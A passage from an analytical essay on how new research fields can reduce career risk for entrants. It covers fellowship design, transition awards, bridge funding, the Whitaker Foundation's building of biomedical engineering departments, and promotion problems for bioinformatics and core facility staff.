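Attitudes may have been as much of an obstacle as skills. Strassenburg, drawing on surveys of employers and recent graduates, reported that companies complained about physicists' "overspecialization and disdain for applied research." Employers with many applicants can be choosy, so the complaint may partly reflect the weak job market. But students who are taught that only university research is worthwhile will probably be worse at applying for other jobs.

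Companies also halved their recruitment of physicists between 1968 and 1970, and Kaiser shows that enrolments in nearly all American university subjects faltered in the early 1970s. A physicist hoping to teach a neighbouring subject could therefore face a weak market there too. Skills are less portable when the other employers who want them depend on the same budgets.

Sometimes only one project closes, as in 1993, when Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a huge particle accelerator under construction in Texas. The wider economy was growing, so people who could program or analyse data had a better chance of finding work than physicists did in 1970. Specialists in accelerator magnets had fewer potential employers. Some particle physicists became Wall Street analysts, but we can learn little from their stories about how many people made the move, how long it took, or what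 happened to less successful colleagues.

Training in bioinformatics was probably more marketable than a thesis in particle theory. But the bioinformatics job market weakened soon after the dot-com crash, when software companies were also cutting jobs. The overlap in skills suggests that graduates could move into data work, but surveys from that time do not show how many did. The overlap was also smaller than it appeared. In the task force's later survey, core facility directors complained that recruits with bachelor's degrees often knew too little statistics, one of the most useful skills for leaving biology.

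### How a programme can make both moves easier

A programme should usually look for recruits in nearby fields first. These recruits have less to learn, and if they have to leave, their old field is still close to the work they have been doing. The programme can find out which fields are close by looking at where researchers have moved. *The Research Space* (Guevara, Hartmann and colleagues, 2016) used the Google Scholar profiles of 319,049 researchers to map how often people publish in each pair of fields. Of the researchers with at least two papers in molecular biology, 46.6% had also published in clinical biochemistry and only 0.95% in economics and econometrics.

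A map of fields based on researchers' past careers predicted which fields a person would enter next better than a map based on citations. The two maps were almost unrelated, so people may not be able to move easily between fields that cite each other. But a map of past careers cannot include a field that barely exists yet, and this one covers only people who created a profile. A new programme could start by asking its best existing researchers what they did before.

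Before adjusting for grades and other differences, Xiang and colleagues found that applicants who made smaller changes of subject were 1.43 points less likely to get into a programme than those who made none, and those who made larger changes were 1.17 points less likely. The difference between the two groups is well within the margin of error, so there is little reason to reject a strong applicant just because their subject is further from the programme's.

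A field may also need people from distant subjects. Xiang and colleagues mention the physicists who helped found molecular biology and the psychologists who changed how economists study decisions. If a funder wants such people for the good of the field, it should cover more of the cost of their move. For example, it could offer them a longer fellowship, or fund a few months back in their old field if they do not find a post.

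Each entrant should also have a sponsor, an established researcher in the new field who works with them and is willing to recommend them. The admissions evidence for this is weak, but the physics committee's explanation of why new graduates fared better also supports it. The main drawback is that sponsorship takes up the sponsor's time, which can be scarce. Sponsorship should continue after the first job, since the experienced physicists of 1970 had more trouble than the new ones. Entrants who have changed fields should also keep in touch with someone in their old field, because they may need a recent reference there.

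Before a course begins, its organisers can list the main methods it will teach and look for current advertisements for jobs outside the field that use them. If they find none, they should consider changing the course or at least tell applicants. They should also check who funds the advertised jobs. If all the outside demand for the methods taught in a computational biology course comes from university laboratories with the same government funder, its graduates have less protection than the number of advertisements suggests.

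Teaching general methods takes time away from specialist knowledge, which employers in the field also want. Core facility directors found that recruits with master's degrees often lacked experience with real biological data. A course can resolve much of this conflict by teaching general methods through the field's own problems. Students who build a statistical model of gene activity learn some biology, and they could later use the same methods on hospital records. The physics committee likewise recommended a solid grounding in fundamentals, however narrow a student's thesis might be.

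An outside employer also needs to judge what an entrant has learned, and the name of a new degree may not help much. The bioinformatics task force found 72 bachelor's, 38 master's and 39 doctoral programmes, with requirements so varied that it had difficulty comparing them. Two courses called "Bioinformatics I" could cover different material. Until a field has agreed standards, a degree in statistics or computer science with a thesis in the new field may be safer than a degree named after the field. The task force proposed a common vocabulary for describing courses, which could make the newer degrees easier to compare.

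Public work, such as a paper, documented software, or a dataset that other people use, gives employers something they can check. Core facility directors reported that even recruits with PhDs were often poor at completing projects, so a small finished project may be more persuasive than a minor part in a large unfinished one. A six-month fellowship could reasonably aim for one small public project, with time set aside to finish it. Companies that keep their research secret can agree in advance what an employee may publish, or provide a reference that describes the employee's work in detail.

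All this advice rests on indirect evidence. Public work, for example, may look more useful than it is because able people are more likely to produce it. But most of these measures take little effort compared with the several years of someone's career that are at stake.

### The risk that people will leave

Some employers worry that teaching portable skills will make people leave, and Becker's theory gives them good reason to. A small institute might spend a year training someone in data analysis, then lose her to a company that doubles her salary. The institute has then paid for training that benefits the company. If she was one of the few people who could supervise newcomers, the field also has less capacity to mentor them.

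How much this matters to the field depends on whether it is short of posts or of experienced people. In the earlier example, 180 people wanted 92 openings, so about half would have had to leave anyway. If someone with a lasting post takes a good job elsewhere, one of the others can take that post. The loss is more serious if the field is short of experienced people. An institute could then offer them permanent contracts, which would address the problem more directly than teaching them less.

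Narrow training can keep people in a field longer, but only because it makes leaving harder. The particle physics students of 1970 had very specialised training, and most of them would still have to leave. Narrow training may also put off good applicants. A software engineer can risk a year in a new field if she knows she can go back, but someone who would have to give up her old career for good will reasonably want better odds of success.

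An employer that pays for expensive general training could ask trainees to stay for a fixed period afterwards, perhaps a year. This is fair if they know about it before they start and the employer guarantees them a job for the same period. Requiring them to repay the full cost whenever they leave would be much harsher, because they might owe the money just as the field's funding collapsed. Before doing either, the employer should ask recent leavers why they went. If most left because their contracts were about to end, making their skills less portable would not have kept them.

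## Designing fellowships that lead to a job

New fields tend to rely on fellowships because a funder can set one up in a few months, without waiting for a university to approve a degree or create a permanent post. But a fellowship can end with no job to follow it. Whether that happens depends heavily on what the funder decides before anyone applies: who holds the money, how long the fellowship lasts, who supervises the fellow, what happens at the end, and how to treat rejected applicants.

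The Burroughs Wellcome Fund, a private American foundation that supports biomedical research, has tried two designs for bringing physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists into biology. Between 1996 and 2000 it chose ten university training programmes to support. Since 2002 it has instead given awards to individual researchers to help them move from a postdoc to a faculty post.

### Who holds the money

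A trainee's pay often comes from the supervisor's research grant, which ties the trainee to the supervisor's project. *Early Career Outcomes*, by Sung, Sankaran and colleagues, describes how Burroughs Wellcome gave its training money to programmes that spanned several departments. Under the funder's rules, each programme had two directors, one from biology and one from physics, mathematics, chemistry or engineering. Most of the money paid for stipends that no single department controlled, so a trainee could belong to two research groups.

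This arrangement continues the stipend if a supervisor's grant renewal comes late, and it lets a trainee who is unhappy with a supervisor move to another group. But the money stays at the university when the trainee leaves, so it doesn't help them get hired elsewhere. The obstacle former trainees mentioned most often was that departments and funding agencies expected expertise in one field and gave little credit for work in a second. Half the programmes reported hiring new interdisciplinary faculty, which may have created posts for a few people like them.

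### What became of the trainees

By 2007, 391 graduate students and postdocs had taken part in the ten programmes. The directors had contact details for 367 of them, and 221 replied when the Fund asked for their CVs (60% of those contacted, or 57% of all participants). Sung and colleagues set aside 69 who did not yet have a doctorate. Of the remaining 152, 92 held what the study calls a permanent position. Seventy-five of the 92 worked in academia, 60 of them on the tenure track. The other 17 worked in companies, government, research institutes and elsewhere.

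Of all 152 PhDs in the study, 60 (39%) were on the tenure track. The study's main percentages are higher because each leaves out the people who fell away at the step before: 82% of those with permanent positions were in academia, and 80% of those academics were on the tenure track. The study also defined "permanent" broadly, including adjunct and visiting professors, instructors and research faculty. Fifteen of the 75 academics held jobs of this kind, some of which were probably not lasting posts. Including the people who did not reply to the survey could raise or lower these figures.

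Sixty of the 152 had no permanent position yet. The study's counts by year of graduation show that most of them had finished recently.

| Year of PhD | Respondents | In a permanent position by 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–1997 | 19 | 18 |
| 1998–2000 | 31 | 31 |
| 2001–2003 | 48 | 29 |
| 2004–2007 | 54 | 14 |

Almost everyone who had graduated by 2000 had found a position. Of the 48 people who graduated between 2001 and 2003, 19 still had no position four to six years later. Some of the difference arose because the later graduates had had less time to find one, and alumni who took postdocs spent an average of about three years in them. The earlier graduates had also looked for work in a better market.

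The study had no comparison group. Sung and colleagues compared their results with those of NIH postdoctoral trainees, 59% of whom were in academia four years after the doctorate. But those trainees were in biomedical fields and were funded before 1993. The 59% also appears to be a share of all trainees, while the Fund's 82% is a share of only those who already had permanent positions. Three of the four people who wrote the study were current or former Fund staff, although they describe their results cautiously, as a baseline.

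The Sloan Foundation and the US Department of Energy also funded postdoctoral fellowships in computational molecular biology for people from mathematics, physics and computer science. There seems to be no published follow-up of those fellows, so even the limited Burroughs Wellcome figures are unusual.

### Awards that continue into a first job

The Fund's later scheme is a transition award, a fellowship that begins in a training post and continues into the holder's first independent one. Burroughs Wellcome Fund's *Career Awards at the Scientific Interface (CASI)* (2026) lists the current award as $560,000 over five years. It provides $100,000 a year for one or two years as a postdoc, then $120,000 a year for the remaining years as a faculty member. Holders who find a faculty post early can take unspent postdoctoral money with them.

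Before releasing the faculty money, the Fund reviews the university's offer letter. It expects the university to commit significantly to the award holder's career, and strongly prefers a tenure-track post with salary support and money to set up a laboratory. The university must name a tenured mentor from a complementary discipline and allow a joint appointment in a second department, which partly addresses the complaint that departments recognise only one field. If the offer is inadequate, the Fund can withhold the remaining money. The award makes its holder cheaper to hire, and these conditions make it harder for the university to keep the saving for itself.

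The Fund had tested this design on an earlier award for mainstream biomedical researchers, worth $500,000 over five years. *Burroughs Wellcome Fund Evaluation Strategy* (Ionescu-Pioggia and Pion, 2006) followed the 126 people whose awards began between 1995 and 1999. By 2003, 97.6% had tenure-track faculty posts and another 1.6% had equivalent posts at the NIH. The Fund also collected data on the start-up money universities gave award holders, and used the averages to press for more when an offer was low.

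These results are far better than those of the training programmes, but the two groups are not comparable. The Fund gave the individual awards to about one applicant in ten, and applicants already averaged 32 months of postdoctoral experience. A graduate student who joined one of the ten programmes was much further from a job. Transition awards also reach few people; Burroughs Wellcome Fund (2025) announced only ten new interdisciplinary award holders that year.

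The NIH runs a larger scheme, usually called the K99/R00 after the codes for its postdoctoral and faculty phases. *Analysis of NIH K99/R00 awards and the career progression of awardees* (Woitowich, Hengel and colleagues, 2024) found that the NIH made about 230 awards a year and that about 89% of holders went on to the faculty phase. Some of the other 11% may have taken good jobs elsewhere. K99 holders have much better prospects than most postdocs, but it is less clear how much of the difference comes from the award.

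### Do fellowships help, or do they pick winners?

A committee that can recognise promising researchers will choose people who go on to do well, even if its money makes no difference to them. Comparing winners with rejected applicants does not solve this problem, because the committee thought the winners were better. Sekhon, Scott and colleagues, in *Retrospective Analysis of the Effects of BWF Interdisciplinary Postdoctoral to Faculty Transition*, report that holders of the Burroughs Wellcome Fund's interdisciplinary awards later won more federal grant money than applicants the Fund had interviewed and rejected, and also outperformed a random sample of K99/R00 holders. These results could reflect the Fund's skill at choosing researchers. Pion and Cordray (2008), in *The Burroughs Wellcome Career Award in the Biomedical Sciences*, adjusted for known differences between winners and unsuccessful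 applicants to an earlier award from the Fund. They found that winners were still more likely to get a faculty post, but concluded that it was nearly impossible to remove all the effects of selection.

A better method is to compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off. Suppose reviewers score applications out of 100 and the funder supports those with 80 or more. An applicant who scored 95 is probably stronger than one who scored 60, but applicants who scored 80 and 79 are hardly different, and another reviewer might have reversed their scores. If applicants just above the cut-off later do much better than those just below it, the award is the likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. They plot later success against the score and look for a jump at the cut-off.

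Funders sometimes depart from the scores, so the jump in funding may be smaller than 100 percentage points. The estimate then becomes:

effect of award = jump in average outcome ÷ jump in share of applicants funded

If the share of applicants funded rises from 10% to 90% at the cut-off, and the average number of later papers rises from 5.0 to 5.8, the award adds 1 paper on average (0.8 more papers ÷ 0.8 increase in the share funded). The result applies to applicants near the cut-off and may not hold for the strongest candidates.

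Jacob and Lefgren, in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, used this method to study NIH applications from 1980 to 2000. A postdoctoral fellowship led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of about 20%. They suggest that the effect is small partly because rejected applicants find other money. A new field with only one or two funders may offer no such alternative, so winning or losing a fellowship could matter more there.

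Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, matched winners of NIH fellowships with unsuccessful applicants who had similar scores and backgrounds. Comparing applicants just above and below the funding cut-off would have been less reliable, because some NIH institutes skip well-scored applications that do not suit their priorities. For people who applied between 1996 and 2008, a fellowship raised the chance of later winning an R01, the standard NIH grant, by 4.6 to 6.1 percentage points, or one additional R01 holder for every 16 to 22 fellowships. Matching cannot account for differences that the NIH did not record, so the true effect could be smaller.

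European studies also find that early-career awards have clearer effects on later funding than on research output. The Scientist reports a Dutch comparison in which early-career applicants just above the cut-off were two and a half times as likely to win a later grant as those just below it. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, studied 814 people who reached the final stage of applying for British Medical Research Council awards. Winners later received more research income but did not publish more, and winning was associated with more citations only among women. In interviews, women praised the protected time and the maternity policies, and 14 of the 24 had taken maternity leave during the award.

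Stavropoulou and Viney excluded 45 rejected applicants who had won a similar award from another funder. This probably removed some of the strongest people from the comparison group, so the benefit to winners may look larger than it was. They also had no information on tenure or promotion. Grants and papers are much easier to trace than jobs, so there is less evidence that fellowships lead to lasting posts.

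### Three months or several years

A funder offering several years of support has to choose people largely on their past work. Burroughs Wellcome requires a first-author paper and makes its final decision more than nine months after the first deadline. Schmidt, Boulanger-Espeut and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award (K99/R00)* that reviewers' scores for the research plan best predicted who won the award. Newcomers to a field are badly placed to write a strong plan.

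In a three-month fellowship, a supervisor can watch the fellow work. This lets the funder take a chance on someone with no publications in the field, and lets the fellow find out what the work is like before giving up much for it. But three months is a small sample, and a good researcher's project can fail for reasons nobody could have foreseen.

The main argument for short fellowships is that they let both sides test the fit before committing to a longer one. Suppose a funder can pay for 100 years of fellows' time, and 40% of entrants will turn out to be unsuited to the field. If it offers 50 two-year fellowships, 20 unsuited people may each spend two years finding out, a total of 40 years. If it instead offers 100 three-month trials, it can then fund 37 two-year places. The other 63 people leave after three months, having spent about 16 years between them, but 23 of them would have been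 good at the work and leave only because there are too few places.

This example assumes that the trials identify the right people and that those who leave can go back to what they were doing. An engineer who takes three months' unpaid leave risks a quarter of a year's pay, but if the employer refuses leave, the engineer has to risk the job to take part. The example also assumes that the longer places exist. Without them, all 100 people finish at the same time and start looking for another fellowship.

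Three months is too short for much training, but it allows one small project and perhaps a recommendation from someone in the field. Burroughs Wellcome got encouraging results from a six-week course in reproductive biology, whose participants tended to stay in the field and published more in its leading journals. But they were already early-career researchers in the subject, so the course only added to their training. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2020) provides stronger evidence that an intense period of research can change a career. The study covered 3,075 medical graduates who applied for research placements at the NIH during the Vietnam War. Those who took part were about twice as likely to choose research-focused jobs as similar applicants who did not get in. But the placements usually lasted two or three years.

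Making a fellowship longer eventually stops improving a fellow's job prospects. Heggeness and colleagues cite one study in which longer postdocs did not lead to better academic jobs, and another in which biomedical PhDs who did a postdoc went on to earn substantially less than those who skipped it. More funding can also keep people in postdocs longer. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* reports that after the NIH budget doubled, the average time in the latest postdoc rose by about four months in biomedicine but fell by about two months in other fields. Two years, with a check after six months, seems reasonable for someone changing fields, because it is long enough to finish a substantial project and short enough that most people can still return to their old occupation.

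### Choosing supervisors

People who ran the Burroughs Wellcome programmes thought it was important to the programmes' success that trainees had two mentors, one from biology and one from a quantitative subject. Trainees who attended both groups' meetings learned the language and literature of both fields, and often brought the groups together. Two mentors also give an entrant two possible references, one of which will be useful outside the new field. But each trainee then takes up two experienced people's time, which a field short of mentors may not be able to spare.

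Former trainees said that learning to communicate and work across disciplines had helped them more than laboratory skills. Several said that meetings with trainees from the other programmes, which cost a funder little to arrange, had helped them learn this. They also valued mentors who encouraged independent thinking and gave them due credit for their work. A funder can ask a supervisor's previous trainees about both before sending anyone new, since a publication list won't show either.

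Some fellows will still be poorly matched with their supervisors. Burroughs Wellcome does not let applicants change their mentor or institution after the first stage of the application, which keeps the competition simple but could trap someone whose supervisor turns out to be a poor fit. A programme for newcomers should let fellows switch supervisors after they start, without reapplying. A three-month fellowship leaves little time to switch, so the supervisor and fellow should agree on a project before the first day.

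### When the money ends

Even successful researchers can face a gap between one award and the next. Woitowich and colleagues found that K99/R00 holders took between 4.6 and 7.4 years from the start of the faculty phase to win a major NIH grant, while the whole award lasts no more than five years. *Guide to assembling a successful K99/R00 application* says most holders secure a grant equivalent to an R01 by the end of the award, but *Trends in NIH-supported career development funding* reports that 30% of those who received a K99 between 2008 and 2012 had an R01 within five years. The guide's definition covers more types of grant, which may explain part of the difference.

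The next grant has also become harder to win. AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* reports that the funding rate for researchers within ten years of their degree fell from 26% in 2024 to 19% in 2025. A later funding gap can be just as harmful. Haggerty and Fenton's *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators* notes that people leave NIH-supported research fastest four to five years after winning their first R01, about when a five-year grant runs out.

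Bridge funding covers the period between one source of money and the next. About 60% of holders of an earlier Burroughs Wellcome award finished with more than $100,000 unspent. The funder provided bridge funding cheaply by letting them keep the money for another three or four years, partly as a reserve in case other funding lapsed. Holders of the interdisciplinary award who are making adequate progress can now get extensions up to their tenure review. But few fellows on a basic stipend will have money left over, so a programme for newcomers needs to set money aside for bridge funding.

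The reserve can be small. If a programme has 20 fellows on $6,000 a month and half of them need three more months, the cost is $180,000, or an eighth of the programme's annual stipends. The money must be available at once, since Tham and colleagues found that NIH laboratories lost people even when the gap in funding was short. It should support a specific plan, such as waiting for a decision in May or searching seriously for work outside the field, because an extension without one takes up fellows' time without improving their prospects.

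Fellows who learn early that their funding is ending may not need bridge funding. According to the blog Nintil, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research charity, gives two years of phase-out funding to investigators whose appointments it does not renew. Few programmes could afford that for newcomers, but most could decide on renewals six months before the money runs out.

The terms of an award can also discourage holders from taking good jobs. A Burroughs Wellcome holder must take a faculty post at a non-profit institution in the United States or Canada to receive the second part of the funding. That rule suits a scheme meant to produce professors, but in a field where many of the long-term jobs are in companies, it would push people towards the scarcer faculty jobs. A funder could let holders who take another suitable job keep a few months' support to finish and publish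 their work.

### Applicants who miss out

Most applicants to a competitive fellowship are rejected, and a rejection can affect their careers as much as an award. In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) compared junior scientists who narrowly missed an NIH R01 grant between 1990 and 2005 with those who narrowly won one. They estimated a 12.6% chance that one near miss would drive a scientist out of the NIH system permanently within a decade.

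Over the next five years, 16.1% of papers by the near-miss applicants who stayed were among the most cited 5% for their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the narrow winners' papers. One explanation is that the weaker or less determined people had left, raising the average of those who remained. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed narrow winners with the fewest highly cited papers until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near-miss group still did better, so departures do not seem to explain the whole difference. Rejection may have made some people work harder or rethink their plans, though the researchers could not observe either directly.

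This doesn't mean rejection is good for applicants as a group. The higher citation rate was measured among people who stayed, and the study shows little about what happened to those who left. Some may have moved to well-paid jobs, since Wang and colleagues cite evidence that PhDs who leave science disproportionately work at large, high-wage organisations. Others may have been stranded. Most R01 applicants also already have a salary, whereas someone rejected for a first fellowship may have no income in the field and could be more likely to leave.

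A funder can treat unsuccessful applicants better by rejecting them early, before they have put much work in. Burroughs Wellcome first asks for only an essay of at most 4,000 characters and one recommendation, and replies within about three months. But it gives no critiques of unsuccessful proposals, so a finalist who came eleventh out of 200 learns no more than one who came fiftieth. Detailed comments on every application would take reviewers a long time, but a sentence telling finalists how close they came would take almost no time. Applicants who narrowly missed an award are also the best people to recommend to other funders and employers, if they agree.

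### A specification

The evidence does not show exactly how long appointments should last or how much notice to give. The terms below are a reasonable starting point for a programme that offers short trials followed by longer fellowships.

| Term | Three-month fellowship | Two-year fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | One small project that both sides can judge | Training and a substantial piece of public work |
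| Notice | Decision on a longer place two weeks before the end | Decision on renewal six months before the end |
| Bridge funding | One month for people awaiting a dated decision | Three months, with three more if a job or award has a start date |
| Next step | A stated number of funded longer places | Named employers or transition awards, with current numbers of openings |
| Published outcomes | Results for everyone who started, at six months, two years and five years | The same, with lasting posts shown separately |

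The next step is the most important part of a fellowship offer and the hardest to provide. It should be as specific as "We have money for 12 two-year places, and 40 people are starting this trial", which lets applicants see that most people will have to leave and plan for it. "Our fellows go on to exciting careers" is too vague for that. If the funder has no longer-term places of its own, it should find out before recruiting how many openings other organisations expect to have.

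Publishing outcomes is cheap by comparison. Burroughs Wellcome's evaluations of its earlier award cost $90,000, excluding staff time, which was less than 0.1% of the money it had awarded. A funder should also keep every applicant's score, so that evaluators can later compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off. A small programme will have too few such applicants in one year for a reliable answer, but it could combine several years or pool its records with similar programmes. Where reviewers cannot separate the last few candidates, drawing lots would be fair and would make the comparison more reliable.

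Without such records, a funder can easily misjudge a programme. The Burroughs Wellcome Fund once stopped paying for another organisation's fellowship in reproductive science after the Fund's staff informally compared the fellows with its own award holders. After the board had made its decision, a formal evaluation found that the fellows had done better in some respects than the staff had thought.

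## Creating lasting posts in universities and institutes

A fellowship pays someone for a few years but adds no lasting post, so fellowships alone only postpone a shortage of jobs. Suppose 100 people a year finish training in a field where 40 lasting posts open each year. If a funder creates 60 two-year fellowships a year, everyone has a place for the first two years. In the third year the first 60 fellows finish, and 160 people compete for 40 posts and 60 new fellowships. From then on, 60 people a year leave the field, the same number as without the scheme, and any who leave after a fellowship are two years older. Even a transition award mostly helps its holder win a post that a university already meant to fill.

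A post lasts only if someone keeps paying for it after the grant ends. An endowment is the safest way to do this, but it is expensive. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year and an endowment can pay out 4% annually, one permanent post requires $5 million. The same money would buy about 35 two-year fellowships at $6,000 a month. Most funders who want lasting posts therefore pay for the first few years and persuade a university to take over.

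### The Whitaker Foundation and biomedical engineering

The Whitaker Foundation, an American charity, created lasting posts in biomedical engineering, which applies engineering to medicine in devices such as artificial joints and cochlear implants. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Biomedical Engineering Willed into Existence* explains that the field had trouble getting public funding because the NIH thought engineering proposals belonged at the National Science Foundation, which thought proposals with a large medical component belonged at the NIH.

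The Whitaker Foundation began work after the manufacturer Uncas Whitaker died in 1975, and it spent more than $700 million on biomedical engineering. Its trustees decided to use up the endowment and close in 2006, which let them raise annual spending from $14 million to between $60 million and $70 million, according to The Scientist's *Whitaker Uses Endowment to Advance Healing*. The foundation helped universities hire professors and develop courses, paid for 13 buildings, and set up company internships at 33 universities. It also supported about 1,500 biomedical engineers early in their careers.

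Boston University won one of the larger awards. According to BU Today's *A milestone for biomedical engineering*, the foundation gave $14 million in 2001 and the university added $18 million. The money helped pay for a new building and 12 new professors. B.U. Bridge (2003) reported that the university had filled eight of the 12 posts by November 2003, so hiring took more than two years even with the money available. The expansion cost about $2.7 million per new professor, including laboratories and some graduate fellowships. The university became responsible for the salaries when the award ended in 2006.

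Other awards went mainly into buildings. The University of Michigan received $10 million, including $8 million for new and renovated space. Such spending may indirectly help create lasting posts, because a university that has built laboratories for a department is probably less likely to close it.

The number of biomedical engineering departments in the United States rose from 22 in the early 1990s to 80, though the Whitaker Foundation did not cause all of this growth. Purdue University's *Purdue BME Receives Special $5M Award from Whitaker Foundation* (2003) credits the foundation's awards with enabling 38 universities to establish departments, while the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Engineering a Foundation's Demise* puts the number at 30. Dividing the foundation's $700 million by 38 gives about $18 million per department, but much of the money went to research and to existing departments.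 Some of the 38 universities might also have opened departments without help.

By the time the foundation closed, the NIH had set up an institute that also funded the field. This institute, for biomedical imaging and bioengineering, had a 2006 budget of nearly $297 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Scientists lose funding opportunities with closing of Whitaker Foundation*. That was more than four times what the foundation had been spending each year. The count of 80 departments was made after the closure, so most of them evidently survived it. A field might do much worse if its main donor left before a public funder arrived.

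### A department needs students, and students need jobs

Universities pay for departments largely because they teach. Washington University's *Uncas A. Whitaker Hall dedicated* (2002) describes a six-year-old biomedical engineering department with ten full-time faculty and more than 270 undergraduates. If the course takes four years, about 67 students graduate each year. If professors stay for 30 years, one post opens every three years, during which about 200 students graduate. The department gives a few researchers excellent jobs, but almost all its students have to find work elsewhere.

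Biomedical engineering did not have enough of those employers. IEEE EMBS, a professional society for the field, reported that 4,374 Americans earned bachelor's degrees in the subject in 2012, and 19,890 people worked as biomedical engineers in 2013. That is between four and five existing jobs for each new graduate, compared with 29 in nuclear engineering. New biomedical engineering graduates earned $43,200 on average, the lowest of any engineering major and nearly $20,000 below the next lowest.

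Medical device companies often preferred to hire mechanical or electrical engineers. A former Medtronic engineer thought it much easier to teach an engineer some anatomy than to guide someone through design work. Biomedical engineering students had to fit biology, chemistry and several kinds of engineering into four years, and many finished with a little knowledge of each.

*Comparison of Job Market and Employer Interest in Undergraduate Engineering Students* (Ortiz-Rosario, Choe and colleagues) found the same preference at Ohio State University between 2013 and 2018. Over five autumn job fairs, companies registered interest in biomedical engineers 107 times, chemical engineers 417 times and mechanical engineers 874 times. In a typical year, employers recruited about 9% of the university's biomedical engineering students for full-time jobs, compared with 20% to 25% in the three other majors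 studied. An earlier case study there, *How do biomedical engineering graduates differ from other engineers*, reports that many high-achieving students had switched to other kinds of engineering, citing difficulty finding internships.

Most of these graduates were probably not stranded. At Ohio State, 54% went on to further study, 30% had accepted jobs in industry and 16% were still looking. Many students choose the subject to prepare for medical school, which would lower the recruitment figures even in a good job market. Others work under different job titles. *Bachelor's degree Bioengineering and biomedical engineering*, from the Canadian government's Job Bank, lists 7% of graduates as software engineers and designers. The low starting pay is harder to explain, although temporary jobs taken before medical school may account for some of it.

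The Whitaker Foundation helped to build departments that needed undergraduates, though it did not decide how many to admit. New professors got secure posts years before anyone knew whether the students would find work.

### Working in someone else's department

Joint appointments, in which two departments share a person's salary or duties, let a university employ people in a new field without founding a department. All 12 of Boston's new professors had secondary appointments, spread across eight other departments. In surveys for the National Academies' *Facilitating Interdisciplinary Research* (2005), 63% of provosts (universities' chief academic officers) said their institutions made joint appointments with shared salaries. But more than three-quarters of respondents said that no more than a tenth of their faculty held one.

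The National Academies committee warned that joint appointees may end up "serving two masters and satisfying neither." Each department may expect a full share of teaching and committee work and judge the person's research by its own standards. The National Research Council's *Convergence* (2014) found that many researchers working across disciplines still had to win promotion and tenure through one main department. This may help explain why those who start their careers between disciplines tend to leave early.

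British bioinformaticians faced similar problems after universities hired them. *Hidden in the Middle* (Lewis, Bartlett and Atkinson, 2016) draws on interviews with 31 scientists at five universities between 2004 and 2009, and on a survey sent in 2010 and 2011 to about 1,000 academics working in or around bioinformatics, of whom 326 replied.

Many of the complaints were about authorship. In the life sciences, the first author has usually done most of the work on a paper and the last author leads the laboratory. Bioinformaticians who had analysed the data were often listed between them, and one research fellow reported sometimes being left off the paper altogether. A senior lecturer in systems biology pointed out that universities urged people to work in interdisciplinary teams but counted only first or last authorship for promotion and for the national assessment of research.

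The parent disciplines also rewarded different things. Biologists wanted journal papers, computer scientists valued conference talks and papers, and bioinformaticians took pride in software that other people used. Biologists dominated many grant panels, and one professor said they often did not recognise software as an achievement. Administrators sometimes did not distinguish bioinformatics research from technical support. One scientist had contributed to several papers in *Nature* and *Science* but was still told to do "real experiments".

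The study by Lewis and colleagues is good evidence of how universities can undervalue this work, but weaker evidence of how often they do, because it reports themes and quotations rather than the share of people who had each problem. People with a grievance may also have been more likely to reply. About a quarter of those who gave their position were professors or readers (a senior British grade), so promotion was clearly possible. But some complaints came from professors, who had little to gain by making excuses for a stalled career.

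### Secure jobs without promotion

Many bioinformaticians work in core facilities, where a job can last longer than a postdoc because it does not depend on a single research project. But many facilities must recover their costs by charging the laboratories they serve, so a fall in grants across the university can still threaten these jobs.

Core facilities also offer few chances of promotion. Of 174 American core facilities in a 2022 survey, 92% had the equivalent of fewer than ten full-time staff, according to G2 Intelligence's *Core laboratory worker compensation highest at mass spectrometry facilities*. In a group of six with one manager, a senior analyst may have to wait for the manager to leave before being promoted.

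*From Recruitment to Retirement* (Schroeder, Fernández-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop for staff of SciLifeLab, a Swedish national facility that employs about 600 people through the country's universities. Of the 25 participants who answered a survey beforehand, 88% had permanent contracts. Respondents generally described their jobs as stable and attractive, but they did not know what they had to do to be promoted. When the organisers presented these findings to the whole workshop, 50 of the 56 people who responded said the findings matched their own situation.

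The sample is small, and people worried about their careers were probably more likely to attend a workshop on careers. Still, these staff had the permanent jobs that most fellows want, so they were not stranded. But a permanent job with no promotion may become harder to leave each year, because research departments will judge applicants on their papers, and the job leaves little time to write them.

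Sweden has begun to create a career ladder for research facility staff. A national report in 2020 recommended two grades of staff scientist, and the Karolinska Institute, a medical university, approved new roles for technical staff in 2023. Other universities were still introducing theirs when Schroeder and colleagues wrote. Just under half of the comments at the workshop were positive. The rest raised concerns about pay, how the grades would fit existing jobs, and unequal prospects for colleagues at the same facility who worked for different universities. The new ladders covered only people with doctorates, who make up two-thirds of the staff.

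An international group has tried to define job grades for bioinformatics facility staff. *Competencies for bioinformatics core facility scientists* (Lloret-Llinares, Carvajal-López and colleagues, 2025), written with help from 48 people at 37 institutions, sets out the skills expected at three levels of scientist and one of manager. Employers can use it to write job descriptions and set standards for promotion. It is too new to know whether it improves pay or keeps people in their jobs, and a small facility will still need money to pay someone at a higher grade.

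The US National Cancer Institute, part of the NIH, has tried funding staff scientists directly. Its *NCI R50 Research Specialist Award* describes grants of up to five years' salary for researchers, data scientists and facility managers who do not run their own laboratories. The aim is to make their careers less dependent on a laboratory head's grants. Holders say that the stability makes them more productive and gives them time to develop new methods. But the institute chose them because they were exceptional, and their testimonials do not show how similar people fared without the award. Only a little over 50 people had received it when that account appeared. The institute was still inviting applications in late 2025 (National Cancer Institute, 2025), but each award remains a fixed-term grant.

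Rules on credit are much cheaper. The CVRC Bioinformatics Core's *Acknowledging the Core* tells users to offer authorship to staff who help design a study, develop a custom analysis or interpret the data, even if the laboratory has paid for the work. A rule like this should mean fewer people are left off papers. It will not help a middle author whose university counts only first and last authors, so promotion committees need to change their rules as well.

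### Data scientists at three American universities

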